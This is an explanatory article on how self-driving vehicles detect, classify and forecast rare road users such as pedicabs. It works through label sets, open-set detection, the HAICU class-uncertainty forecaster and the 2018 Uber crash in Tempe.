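# How self-driving vehicles handle pedicabs and other rare road users

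## What a self-driving vehicle needs to know about another road user

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck that travels on public roads without a human driving it. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive it instead. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

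Self-driving vehicles mostly encounter cars, trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. They occasionally encounter pedicabs, which are three-wheeled cycle taxis whose driver pedals in front of a passenger bench, as well as horse-drawn carriages, mobility scooters and unicycles. Engineers have far fewer recordings of these rarer road users to train a system on. The problems they cause differ from one part of the system to another, which is easiest to see by first following how the system handles an ordinary cyclist.

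Waymo's safety report (2020) divides driving into four questions: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The vehicle determines where it is by matching its sensor data against a detailed map. Perception, forecasting and planning address the other three questions, in that order.

### One cyclist, from sensor to steering

Suppose a woman is riding at 15 miles per hour in a bike lane, a little ahead of a robotaxi and to its right. Thirty metres in front of her, someone has parked a trailer across the lane.

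The vehicle's lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, so the cyclist first appears as a cluster of points in three dimensions. Radar measures how fast she is approaching or receding. Cameras add colour and detail, such as a helmet or an outstretched arm. Waymo (2021) says in a guide to its perception system that its lidar reaches up to 300 metres in any light, and that combining the sensors helps the system catch errors. For instance, a camera may pick up a stop sign that is only a reflection in a shop window, and the 3D shape measured by the lidar reveals the mistake.

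Nothing in the raw returns marks where the cyclist ends and the road begins. Perception has to work that out, usually with a neural network. Wong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unknown Instances for Autonomous Driving*, describe one such network, built at Uber's self-driving group. It treats the scene as a grid viewed from above. For every cell of the grid, and for every class on its list, it produces a confidence score, an offset to the object's centre, and a box with a width, a length and a heading. There is thus one set of numbers for "a vehicle centred near here" and another for "a pedestrian centred near here". (Their own system uses the boxes only as an aid to training; other detectors pass them on as the result.)

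The system repeats this process many times a second and links successive detections of the cyclist into a track. From the track, it can estimate her sideways speed and tell whether she is accelerating or has begun to drift left, which it couldn't do from a single moment. Tracking also lets the system allow for a road user that has gone out of view, such as a car hidden behind a truck.

The vehicle then predicts where each road user will go. Amazon Science describes how Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, does this. Software draws the scene as a top-down image with about 60 layers, which hold the road layout, the other road users and details such as whether a pedestrian is holding a phone. Every tenth of a second, a neural network turns that image into a probability distribution over possible paths for each moving thing, up to about eight seconds ahead. Training the network doesn't require labeling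 the answers by hand, because the recordings already show where everything went.

At 15 miles per hour, the cyclist covers about 54 metres in eight seconds. A forecast that only extended her current motion would have her hit the trailer after four and a half seconds. In a 2019 post, Waymo shows its system forecasting in this situation that the rider will leave the bike lane to get around the trailer. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's own path and speed, can then slow down or leave her a gap before she moves out of the lane.

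Companies no longer build these steps as separately as the description suggests. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's move from many specialised modules, such as one for pedestrians and another for cars, to a few large models. These models still follow the same sequence, though. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component combines the sensor data and outputs objects and their attributes, another forecasts what other road users will do and generates paths for the vehicle, and a separate layer checks those paths. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

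### What the class adds to the measurements

Some of the planner's information about the cyclist comes from measurement. Lidar measures her position and the extent of the surfaces facing the car, and radar and tracking together give her speed. The system can make these measurements without identifying what she is, as it could for a cardboard box or a camel.

The rest depends on the class the vehicle assigns to the road user, starting with size. Lidar reaches only the side of an object that faces it, so the vehicle measures the near edge of the bounding box and estimates the far edge using a model trained on labelled examples. If those examples were all bicycles, the estimate will fit a bicycle.

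The forecast depends more heavily on the class. Waymo's 2020 report notes that pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists may look alike but behave very differently: pedestrians are slower than the other two and can change direction more suddenly. The class also determines which parts of the map matter, since a cyclist will probably stay in a bike lane and a car will probably stay out of it. Waymo's *National Safety Month*, a question-and-answer page on cycling, notes that the company's maps include bike lanes and that its system is learning to recognise cyclists' hand signals. Waymo also builds local laws into its system, such as rules on when a car may turn right across a bike lane, according to Let's Talk Self-Driving, a public-education campaign.

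The vehicle also needs to know how much room to leave. Waymo's planner allows extra space for cyclists and pedestrians, and Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) adds that its vehicles leave more room when passing cyclists where they can. If the vehicle misclassifies a road user, it may leave the wrong amount of space even if it knows exactly where that road user is.

If the measurements are good, a road user's class hardly matters for forecasts over a very short interval, but it matters more further ahead. If the class leads the vehicle to assume a speed two metres per second too high, the forecast position is wrong by 20 centimetres after a tenth of a second, when a new measurement corrects it. The same forecast is wrong by 16 metres eight seconds ahead. A vehicle can therefore usually avoid hitting something in the next moment without knowing what it is, but a decision to overtake it,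 merge or turn across its path depends on the later part of the forecast, where the class matters most.

Correctly classifying a road user as a cyclist narrows the range of likely behaviour but does not reduce it to one path. According to the same Waymo article on cyclists, a person can be walking a bike along the sidewalk one moment and riding at 30 miles per hour the next, and cyclists also travel between lanes and against traffic.

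### The object that is not on the list

Human annotators go through recorded drives, mark the objects and assign each a class from a fixed list, the label set. A network trained on those recordings can use only the classes on that list. Engineers call this the closed-set condition. In the open-set condition, the system must also handle objects outside the list.

The list of classes can be so short that many objects fit none of them. One of the two datasets in Wong and colleagues' study had four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, motorbike and road. To test their method, the researchers marked individual objects that fitted none of these and found 10,127 in the test set's 1,000 short driving scenarios, about ten in each.

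Longer lists of classes reduce the problem, and so do broad classes. Waymo groups tandems, bikes with child seats and unicycles together as cyclists and trains its system on all of them. This works acceptably for a tandem, which moves much like a bicycle. When a new kind of object differs more from the available classes, as a pedicab does, one of three things can happen.

A self-driving vehicle may assign an unfamiliar road user to a class it already has. Suppose its network has only three classes, car, cyclist and pedestrian, and converts its scores into probabilities that must sum to one. Given a pedicab, it might return 0.55 for cyclist, 0.35 for car and 0.10 for pedestrian (invented figures). The most probable class is always one of these three, so the vehicle forecasts the pedicab's movement as if it were a cyclist.

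A detector may miss an object that doesn't resemble any of its classes. Many detectors, including the one Wong and colleagues built, score each class separately and drop any candidate whose score falls below a threshold. An unfamiliar object can score low for every class and be left off the list of detected objects, even though its lidar points are still in the data.

Training can make this outcome more likely. A detector learns from locations that contain a labelled object and locations that do not, and an object that annotators did not label falls in the second group. If the network responds to that object, training counts the response as a false alarm and adjusts the network to respond less. A common refinement, which Wong and colleagues also use, concentrates on the false alarms with the highest scores. An unlabelled pedicab could easily be among them, because its driver looks much like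 a cyclist. Wong and colleagues similarly worry that an earlier method for video, which first proposed objects and then classified them, might learn to suppress objects that appeared unlabelled in the training examples.

The system may also report the object as "unknown", which is the right result but hard to achieve. It has to tell the object apart from the background and also avoid assigning it to a familiar class, which *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) treats as separate problems. A low class probability is an unreliable sign that an object is unfamiliar. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) trained several networks on 19 known classes and tested them on real streets containing ladders, shopping carts, cardboard boxes and other objects outside those classes. They ranked lidar points by how unsure each network was of its best guess. On a scale where 50 is no better than chance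 and 100 is perfect separation of unfamiliar from ordinary points, one network scored 79 and another 26. The score of 26 means that the second network tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar objects than about the ordinary street.

A method designed to detect unfamiliar objects did better, but still not well. When it caught 95% of the points on unfamiliar objects, it also flagged 32.66% of ordinary points. The unfamiliar objects in the test scenes averaged only about 300 points per lidar frame (calculated from the paper's totals), so false alarms at that rate far outnumber them. When Yan and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance on separate scenes, the overlap between the points the method labeled unknown and those that really were unknown was 1.07% (points in both groups divided by points in either).

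These research models were trained on modest public datasets and work from one frame at a time. Most of the test objects were stationary items near the road, not people riding something. A company that tracks objects over time and has far more data ought to do better. But any detector sensitive enough to report every strange object will also report some ordinary patches of street, and a car that brakes for those endangers whoever is behind it.

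*LOC (2025)*, a paper on mapping occupied space around a vehicle, argues that training sets cannot cover every category in practice, and that detecting unknown classes matters more in driving than naming objects in detail. That seems right for avoiding a collision in the next second, but forecasting a road user's movement further ahead is harder without knowing its class.

### The long tail

Taken together, objects outside the label set are common enough to matter, even though any single kind may be too rare to worry about. Engineers call this collection of individually rare objects and situations the long tail.

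An object that is rare for one driver can be common for a large fleet. For example, if a vehicle meets a certain kind of object once every 100,000 miles, a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would see one about once a decade. A fleet that drives a million miles a day would meet ten a day. Encounters also add up across different kinds of object. If 200 kinds each turn up once in a million miles, the same fleet would have 200 such encounters a day, or one every 5,000 miles.

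A million miles a day is about twice what Waymo's fleet now drives. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gave a total of more than 220 million miles through March 2026. The total through June was 271.3 million, which implies roughly 550,000 miles a day. At that rate, an object that appears once in 100,000 miles would appear five or six times a day. Waymo says its vehicles navigate "one in a million" events every week.

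A rare vehicle may be missing from the training data. If a fleet meets one every 100,000 miles on average, and encounters are independent, there is about a 37% chance that 100,000 miles of recordings contain no examples. Real encounters are less evenly spread, because rare vehicles tend to gather in particular districts and at particular events. A fleet can therefore drive a very long way without meeting one and then open service in a neighbourhood where they are common.

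### Undetected, misclassified, wrongly forecast

When a self-driving vehicle responds poorly to an unusual road user, the error may have occurred at any of three points, and each creates a different problem for the planner.

If perception does not detect an object, the planner treats the space as free, and no step after perception can correct the error. This is one reason Waymo's 2020 report describes independent collision-avoidance systems that slow or stop the vehicle when the primary system misses something in its path.

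When the system misclassifies an object, it still tracks it in roughly the right place and at roughly the right speed, but the assumptions it makes from the class can be wrong. The bounding box may be too short, the predicted turns may be those of another kind of vehicle, and the safety margin may be too small. Sometimes the error does no harm. A system that mistakes a recumbent tricycle for an ordinary bicycle will probably still respond to it sensibly.

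A self-driving system can detect a common type of vehicle, classify it correctly and still predict the wrong path for it, because the vehicle is moving in a way that is rare for its class.

One failure often leads to another. Misclassifying an object commonly leads to a wrong forecast, and an object detected only intermittently will have a broken track, which makes any forecast poor. These failures can be impossible for a bystander to tell apart, since a car that brakes too late looks the same in every case. An investigator needs the vehicle's records to see whether the object was on the list of detected objects, how it was classified from moment to moment, and where the system predicted it would go. The repair depends on which failure occurred. Training on thousands of newly labelled pedicabs may help a detector recognise one, but it will not correct the forecast for a familiar vehicle that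 is moving in an unfamiliar way.

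## A pedicab with no class of its own

A pedicab is a pedal-powered taxi with a bench over its two rear wheels that usually holds two or three passengers. It is much wider than a bicycle and several times heavier when full. It travels at cycling speed or below, pulls away slowly, and stops at the kerb wherever somebody wants to get on or off.

In Austin, pedicabs and robotaxis use the same streets. The city licenses pedicab drivers, requires regular inspections and caps the number of pedicabs at 300. It describes them as especially useful downtown and during major events. Axios' *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat next time* (2025) reported that Uber began offering Waymo's cars in the city that March, and Waymo's list of Austin neighbourhoods starts with the heart of downtown. A car working there on a festival weekend may pass pedicabs all evening, even though they are a tiny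 share of the traffic the whole fleet meets.

There appears to be no public report of a robotaxi colliding with a pedicab. This is fairly weak evidence that it has never happened, because such a collision would be hard to find in the records. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. An *NHTSA SGO crash report* on a collision in San Francisco in October 2023 describes the other party as a cyclist and blanks out the street names. If a company described a pedicab driver in the same way, a search for pedicabs would miss the report. The order at first covered any physical contact, but since June 2025 it has set thresholds, so a light scrape may no longer appear in the records.

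Published first-hand accounts from pedicab drivers who work around robotaxis are also hard to find, at least in Austin. The encounters below are therefore invented, and the pedicab driver's experience in them is inferred from the distances and speeds.

### Which label an annotator would choose

How a self-driving vehicle treats a pedicab depends first on how annotators labelled pedicabs in its training data. Companies generally keep their labelling rules private, but the datasets they release to researchers show some possible labels.

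Waymo's public dataset has no obvious class for a pedicab. The *Waymo Open Dataset* page in the documentation for py123d, a software library that converts driving datasets, lists five types of 3D box: vehicle, pedestrian, sign, cyclist and unknown. Waymo's separate data for training forecasters has vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and other, according to py123d. An annotator could call a pedicab a cyclist because someone is pedalling it, or a vehicle because it is wide and carries passengers. "Other" would also be defensible, but a forecaster learns little from a class that may also contain very different things.

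If a pedicab is labelled as a vehicle, researchers would lose the link between its camera box and its lidar box, because Waymo supplies matching identity numbers only for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo also labels individual lidar points from a longer list, which includes "bicyclist", "bicycle", "pedestrian" and "other vehicle". An annotator might reasonably mark the driver as "bicyclist" and the passenger bench as "other vehicle", splitting the pedicab between two classes.

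A longer list of classes doesn't guarantee a place for rare vehicles either. *nuScenes* (2020), a widely used dataset from two countries, starts with 23 classes. For its detection task, the researchers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten classes, none for pedicabs. Each annotation is one box around one object at one moment. If annotators marked a pedicab twice a second for 20 seconds, it would contribute 40 annotations, so reaching 10,000 would take 250 such encounters.

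*nuScenes Revisited* (2025), a retrospective on the dataset, lists the broad range of classes as one of the dataset's strengths because it lets users focus on rare classes. Anyone who works with all 23 classes can do this, but researchers who compare detectors on the standard task use the reduced list. A detector trained on that list may learn to suppress objects in the removed classes, as the previous section explained.

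Written definitions can still leave a vehicle's class unclear. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, describes bicycles as human-powered and pedal-driven, and groups motorised bikes with motorcycles as two-wheeled motor vehicles. Austin has an ordinance on electric-assist motors for pedicabs. A pedicab with such a motor has pedals, some motor power and three wheels, so two careful annotators could put it in different classes.

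If annotators labeled half the pedicabs in the training data "cyclist" and the other half "vehicle", the detector would tend to give both classes similar scores when it detected a pedicab. A small change in viewing angle could then decide which class scored higher, so the self-driving car might classify the same pedicab one way from behind and another way from alongside.

Cyclist is probably the best of the usual labels for a pedicab. Guidelines from Argo AI, a former self-driving company, published by Autonomous Vehicle International, recommend treating cyclists as a separate class and training on varied examples, including recumbents, electric bikes, unicycles and bicycles with trailers. Waymo also includes tricycles and velomobiles (enclosed pedal vehicles) among the things its system needs to recognise. A pedicab is similar to a tricycle, and its speed is roughly that of the cyclist class.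 Moving bicycles in *nuScenes* average 4 metres per second, compared with 6.6 for cars and 1.3 for pedestrians.

The "cyclist" label works less well for predicting manoeuvres. The Argo guidelines, as The Robot Report describes them, call for forecasting models built specifically for cyclists, which should anticipate habits such as riding between lanes of traffic or getting off to walk the bike. A pedicab is usually too wide to ride between lanes. But it pulls over mid-block throughout the day to let passengers out, and what the vehicle had tracked as one cyclist is then a stationary obstacle with two or three pedestrians stepping off it. A model trained only on ordinary bicycles will give very little probability to these stops and some to manoeuvres a pedicab can't make.

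### How a wrong class changes the gap

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 12 metres per second (about 27 miles per hour), 30 metres behind a pedicab moving at 4 metres per second. If neither changes speed, the gap shrinks by 8 metres every second. After *t* seconds it is 30 − 8*t* metres, so the gap is 6 metres after 3 seconds, and the robotaxi hits the pedicab after 3.75 seconds.

The robotaxi has plenty of room to slow down. To settle 5 metres behind the pedicab, it has to lose 8 metres per second of closing speed while the gap shrinks by 25 metres. Dividing the closing speed squared by twice that distance (64 ÷ 50) gives a steady braking rate of about 1.3 metres per second squared (m/s²), which passengers would hardly notice.

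If the system classifies the pedicab as a car, it might forecast an acceleration of 1.5 m/s², because a car moving at 4 metres per second on an open street is usually speeding up, perhaps after leaving a traffic light. The forecast gap is then 30 − 8*t* + 0.75*t*² metres, which comes to 12.75 metres after three seconds, more than twice the real 6.

The longer forecast is worse. The gap in this formula shrinks to 8.7 metres after about 5.3 seconds, when the imaginary car reaches the robotaxi's speed, and then grows again. A planner relying on this forecast would calculate that the robotaxi doesn't need to brake to avoid a collision, although one is less than four seconds away.

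New measurements will reveal the error, but not immediately. After a tenth of a second, the pedicab is less than a centimetre behind its forecast position and 0.15 metres per second slower than forecast. Measurement noise can easily hide differences this small. After a second, it is 75 centimetres behind and 1.5 metres per second slower than forecast. By then, a forecaster that gives enough weight to the track should have stopped predicting that the pedicab will accelerate. One that gives more weight to the class may keep predicting that the acceleration is about to begin.

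Each second of delay makes the necessary braking harder:

| Braking begins | Gap at that moment | Steady braking needed to settle 5 m behind |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 30 m | 1.3 m/s² |
| After 1 second | 22 m | 1.9 m/s² |
| After 2 seconds | 14 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| After 3 seconds | 6 m | 32 m/s² |

The last figure is impossible, since a car on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 m/s² at most. Braking at that limit after three seconds would still avoid a collision, but the robotaxi would end up 2 metres behind the pedicab instead of 5.

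Updating the forecast ten times a second doesn't solve the problem if every update repeats the mistake. A simplified planner might always apply the gentlest braking that would keep the robotaxi 5 metres behind the pedicab if the forecast were right. If the forecast wrongly has the pedicab accelerating at 1.5 m/s², the planner always brakes 1.5 m/s² too weakly. When the gap has shrunk to 10 metres, the robotaxi is still closing at about 6.1 metres per second, compared with 3.6 under a correct forecast. A real planner keeps larger margins and has independent collision checks, so it would probably intervene before this became an emergency, though the braking would still be abrupt.

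The pedicab driver faces forward, and the passengers sit between the driver and the car approaching from behind, so the driver may first notice trouble from a passenger's reaction or the sound of tyres. Waymo reports that cyclists and other vulnerable road users commonly worry about whether a human driver has seen them and what that driver will do next. A car that approaches at full speed and brakes in the last second leaves them uncertain about both until then. The pedicab driver may also swerve toward the kerb, and the car's forecast of the pedicab's path would then be out of date even if the car had already corrected it.

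Pedicabs spend much of their time waiting for customers, and a self-driving system could easily mistake one parked at the kerb for street furniture or an empty trailer. Suppose the system classifies it as a stationary object and keeps that classification after the pedicab has pulled out and reached 4 m/s. The robotaxi then predicts a collision in 2.5 seconds. To stop 5 metres short, it has to brake at 2.9 m/s², more than twice what the situation requires.

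If the robotaxi kept braking, it would stop after just over four seconds, with the pedicab nearly 22 metres ahead and still moving. More likely, the next few measurements would show the pedicab moving away and the robotaxi would ease off the brakes, though it might brake again if its software still gave the pedicab's assigned class more weight than its tracked motion. The person most at risk is the driver behind the robotaxi, who sees no reason for it to slow down.

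This confuses the pedicab driver more than it frightens them, because the car behind has plenty of room to follow or overtake but does neither. Pedicab drivers would usually look back and wave a human driver past. Waymo acknowledges that its vehicles can't nod, wave or make eye contact, and says its teams try to convey a vehicle's intentions through subtle cues in how it drives. Braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist gives the pedicab driver a misleading cue.

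A self-driving vehicle may pass a pedicab more closely than intended if its system gives the pedicab a bicycle's width. Waymo's *Advocacy meets innovation*, an article on its work with a national cycling group, says that its vehicles are designed to leave cyclists at least three feet (91 centimetres) when passing, and often more. Suppose a pedicab is 1.3 metres wide, but the system represents it with a correctly centred box 0.6 metres wide, the width of a bicycle. The pedicab then sticks out 35 centimetres on each side of the box. A robotaxi that leaves exactly three feet beside the box will pass 56 centimetres (less than two feet) from the passenger bench.

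This mistake can occur even when the speed and the forecast path are perfect, but only if the system gives the class more weight than the lidar. From directly behind, the lidar can measure the full width of the bench, and a box fitted to those points would be about right. The risk is greater when a parked van hides part of the pedicab, when the pedicab is so far away that it returns only a few points, or when perception draws a box around the driver and front wheel but leaves out the bench.

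A car passing this closely leaves the pedicab driver no room to steer around a pothole or an opening car door. The driver also can't tell that the car was keeping to its three-foot rule for a narrower vehicle, and would reasonably conclude that it hadn't detected the pedicab or had ignored it.

Even "slow cyclist", the best available label for a pedicab, causes trouble when the pedicab stops for passengers. Suppose the robotaxi has slowed to 4 metres per second and is following 10 metres behind when the pedicab begins to pull over, slowing by 1 m/s². A forecast based on cyclists riding along a street would have the pedicab cover 12 metres in the next three seconds. It covers only 7.5, so the gap shrinks to 5.5 metres instead of staying at the forecast 10. At these speeds the robotaxi can easily correct the error. The stop itself is harder to handle, because a cyclist who stops in the road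 generally moves off again soon, while a pedicab may spend a minute unloading and collecting the fare. A robotaxi that keeps forecasting an imminent departure could sit behind it the whole time, with traffic building up behind.

### Forecasting with every class probability

In most of these examples, the forecast depends on a single class. In a conventional system, perception calculates a probability for each class but passes only the most likely class to the forecaster.

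Discarding the lower probabilities can hide the danger. Suppose perception gives the pedicab a probability of 0.50 for car, 0.40 for cyclist and 0.10 for pedestrian (invented figures again). A forecaster that receives only "car" predicts a gap of 12.75 metres after three seconds. If it also received the 0.40 for cyclist, it could forecast a substantial chance that the gap will be only 6 metres. The planner could then start slowing gently, and would lose little time if the pedicab accelerated like a car.

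*Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) introduces HAICU, a forecaster that uses all the class probabilities. It extends Trajectron++, an earlier forecaster that has separate components for each class and must be given the class that applies. In one of the paper's examples, Trajectron++ makes a sensible forecast for a car. When the same car is labelled a pedestrian, the forecast spreads out so widely that the self-driving vehicle abruptly changes its planned path.

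HAICU uses up to two seconds of a road user's history, sampled ten times a second. Each sample is a list of numbers giving the road user's position, velocity and acceleration, followed by the probability that it belongs to each class. For the invented pedicab, the list would end in 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. A recurrent neural network condenses this history into a summary, which it updates one step at a time. Another does the same for nearby road users, since a cyclist's path depends partly on the car beside her.

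The forecaster then allows for different broad behaviours, such as turning or carrying straight on. It does this with a hidden variable that has 25 possible values, whose meanings it works out during training. The forecast combines them in a weighted sum:

p(y | x, c) = Σ p(y | x, z, c) × p(z | x, c)

Here y is the future path, x is the observed motion of the road users, c is their class probabilities, and the sum runs over the 25 values of the hidden variable z. The class probabilities appear in both terms on the right, so they affect the probability the forecaster assigns to each behaviour and the path it predicts for that behaviour.

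HAICU uses the same network for every class, and its forecasts allow any road user to move in any direction. Some forecasters restrict cars to movements that a steered vehicle can make. HAICU does not, because it treats a road user's class as uncertain and the restriction would be wrong for a pedestrian.

#### Two datasets with opposite faults

Ivanovic and colleagues first tested HAICU on the Lyft Level 5 dataset, which contains 1,118 hours of driving in Palo Alto. At the time it was the only public dataset that included class probabilities. The most likely class changed at least once for 2.1% of road users and other objects. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a named class, but about 14,500 objects switched between two named classes. A car about 20 metres away was reclassified as a pedestrian in the middle of an intersection, and a pedestrian waiting to cross less than 10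 metres away was reclassified as a car.

When the researchers replaced each classification with the majority vote over half a second, they corrected only 1–3% of the switches, so these weren't just momentary glitches. A class that keeps changing can also disrupt the track and forecast built on it, as happened before the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona.

The Lyft probabilities were poorly suited to the experiment because they were almost always close to 0 or 1. Even when the system switched between classes for the same object, it assigned near-certainty to each one. If all but one of the probabilities are zero, the full set tells a forecaster no more than the top class alone.

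The researchers therefore built their own dataset, called PUP, from a self-driving fleet in Tokyo. It has 1,637 ten-second scenes and 11 classes, and it keeps the raw probabilities from every frame. They measured how spread out these were using entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and about 2.40 when all 11 are equally likely. Cars averaged 1.10 and bicycles averaged 1.60, which is about the entropy of five equally likely classes.

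PUP's classifier seems to have been considerably less confident than its accuracy justified, whereas Lyft's was too confident. The average entropy of PUP's class probabilities was 1.10 over 11 classes, which implies by calculation that the most likely class had an average probability of at most about 0.76. Yet the classifier's first choice was right 96.8% of the time when the researchers checked it against human labels from the region. HAICU's results on PUP show what a forecaster can do with spread-out probabilities, and they might differ for a classifier whose confidence matched its accuracy.

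#### How much the probabilities helped

The researchers compared HAICU with four alternatives. MATS and Trajectron++ both assume that the class is known. "Multi-Head" makes a separate forecast for every class and weights each by the probability of that class. "One-Hot" is the most informative comparison because it is HAICU itself with the probability of the most likely class set to 1 and all the others set to 0. The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions after three seconds.

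| Forecaster | What it does with the class | Error on Lyft | Error on PUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Assumes one class is correct | 2.90 m | 2.12 m |
| Trajectron++ | Uses separate components for the assumed class | 1.05 m | 1.52 m |
| Multi-Head | Makes one forecast per class and weights them | 0.99 m | 1.64 m |
| One-Hot | Uses one shared network and the likeliest class | 0.95 m | 1.41 m |
| HAICU | Uses one shared network and every probability | 0.94 m | 1.35 m |

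On PUP, HAICU's error was 17 centimetres smaller than Trajectron++'s. The error of One-Hot, which ignores all the probabilities except the largest, was 11 centimetres smaller than Trajectron++'s, so most of the improvement came from sharing one network among the classes. Only 6 centimetres came from the extra probabilities, which is a small difference given the standard errors of the two averages (3 and 4 centimetres).

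The probabilities made a clearer difference to how well the forecasts captured uncertainty. The researchers also scored each method on the probability it gave to the path the road user actually took. HAICU beat One-Hot by a statistically significant margin, equivalent to about 13% more probability density on the true path. This may matter more to a planner than the 6 centimetres, since it has to prepare for the plausible paths and not just the most likely one.

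The effect also varied between classes. Using all the probabilities cut the three-second error for bicycles on PUP from 1.23 to 1.13 metres and barely changed it for cars. The error rose from 0.86 to 0.98 metres for motorcycles and from 1.53 to 1.60 metres for large vehicles. Motorcycles were only 0.3% of the objects, so their result rests on few examples, but it suggests that the extra information can also make predictions worse.

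Averages may understate the method's value in the cases that matter here. Ivanovic and colleagues show one vehicle whose entropy was 2.06, close to the maximum. Trajectron++ and One-Hot both forecast that it would travel farther than it did, the same kind of error as mistaking the pedicab for an accelerating car. HAICU's predicted final position was 3.9 metres closer to the true one than either of theirs. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, so it shows that such an improvement is possible but gives little indication of how often it happens. But the comparison favoured Trajectron++ in one respect. The researchers gave it a single fixed class for each road user, the one that had most often been the likeliest, so it didn't have to handle the changes in class that a vehicle on the road would face.

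Multi-Head did worse on PUP than Trajectron++, which is surprising because weighting a separate forecast for each class seems the obvious way to use the probabilities. The researchers think its outputs interfered with each other during training. When the class is uncertain, the car and bicycle forecasts both learn to match the same real path and become less distinct.

#### What the method can do for a pedicab

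HAICU would help most with a pedicab that the perception system can't classify confidently. The researchers tested how it handles this uncertainty by editing the class probabilities directly. When they made every class equally likely, the forecast spread out. When they labeled every road user a pedestrian, it predicted walking speeds even for the cars. The forecast changed smoothly as they adjusted the probabilities between these extremes, so a small shift from "cyclist" to "car" wouldn't make the planner switch abruptly from one path to another.

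The forecaster still has to interpret the probabilities using its training data. A mixture of 0.50 for car and 0.40 for cyclist would mostly have come from ordinary cars and bicycles that the sensors detected poorly, so HAICU would learn to forecast the range of things those cars and bicycles did next. That range may happen to include a pedicab's steady 4 metres per second, but there is no reason for it to include a sudden stop at the kerb to let passengers out. If perception is confidently wrong and gives the pedicab 0.98 for car, the other probabilities are too small to affect the forecast.

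Both datasets have an "unknown" class, so the probabilities can in principle express that an object is none of the named things. In practice, "unknown" was one more category with its own typical members. In the Lyft data, it covered 71.8% of the objects, and most of them probably hardly moved. Trajectron++ forecast their positions three seconds ahead with an average error of 28 centimetres, compared with 62 centimetres for pedestrians and 1.74 metres for cars. In PUP, the class had only about 200 objects, and the classifier was almost certain about them, with an average entropy of 0.05. A low-confidence guess about a strange vehicle would therefore usually be spread over the named classes.

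A pedicab classified as "unknown" could get a forecast learned from stationary objects, the error that makes the robotaxi brake too hard. HAICU also uses the pedicab's track, which would show it moving, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the track would outweigh the class. A designer could instead give every class equal probability whenever an object looks unfamiliar, which would produce the wide forecast that the researchers created by hand. The system would then need to detect unfamiliar objects reliably, which the detectors tested by Yan and colleagues did not do.

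## The 2018 Tempe crash: a pedestrian whose class kept changing

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a self-driving system gives an object's class more weight than its track. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue when a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed her. The system had classes for pedestrians and bicycles, which are both common, but a person walking beside a bicycle at night, away from any crosswalk, fitted neither class well, and the system never settled on one.

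The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's recordings. The *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the software in more detail.

The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 SUV that Uber had fitted with lidar, radars, cameras and its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving division, according to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

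### The last six seconds

The SUV was travelling at about 44 mph in a 45 mph zone, in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking from the median on its left towards the kerb on its right. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The system reported no sensor faults and continued to detect her until the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Forecast path | Vehicle response |
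|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Plans to slow gently for a right turn ahead, not for her |
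| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

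Herzberg's movement was consistent with a steady walk across the road. The lane widths in the NTSB's report imply that she covered about 30 feet (9 metres) between the first detection and the impact, a brisk walking pace of roughly 1.6 metres per second. At that steady pace, she would have entered the left through lane just under four seconds before impact and begun to reach the SUV's lane about a second and a half before it, which matches the recorded positions. The system never forecast that she would cross the road.

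### How a change of class erased her movement

Uber's system had four classes for moving objects and obstacles: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", which meant unknown. It forecast an object's path by combining the object's track with a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was normally to continue along that lane.

But when the class changed, the forecaster stopped using the earlier track and treated the object as new, even though perception had detected something in the same part of the road all along.

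If the system measured Herzberg's position ten times a second, each measurement would place her about 16 centimetres further to the right. Two or three measurements would suggest that she was crossing, and ten would make it fairly clear. If the system discarded all but the latest, it couldn't tell whether she was moving. Radar couldn't easily measure her movement either, because she was walking across the SUV's path, not towards or away from it.

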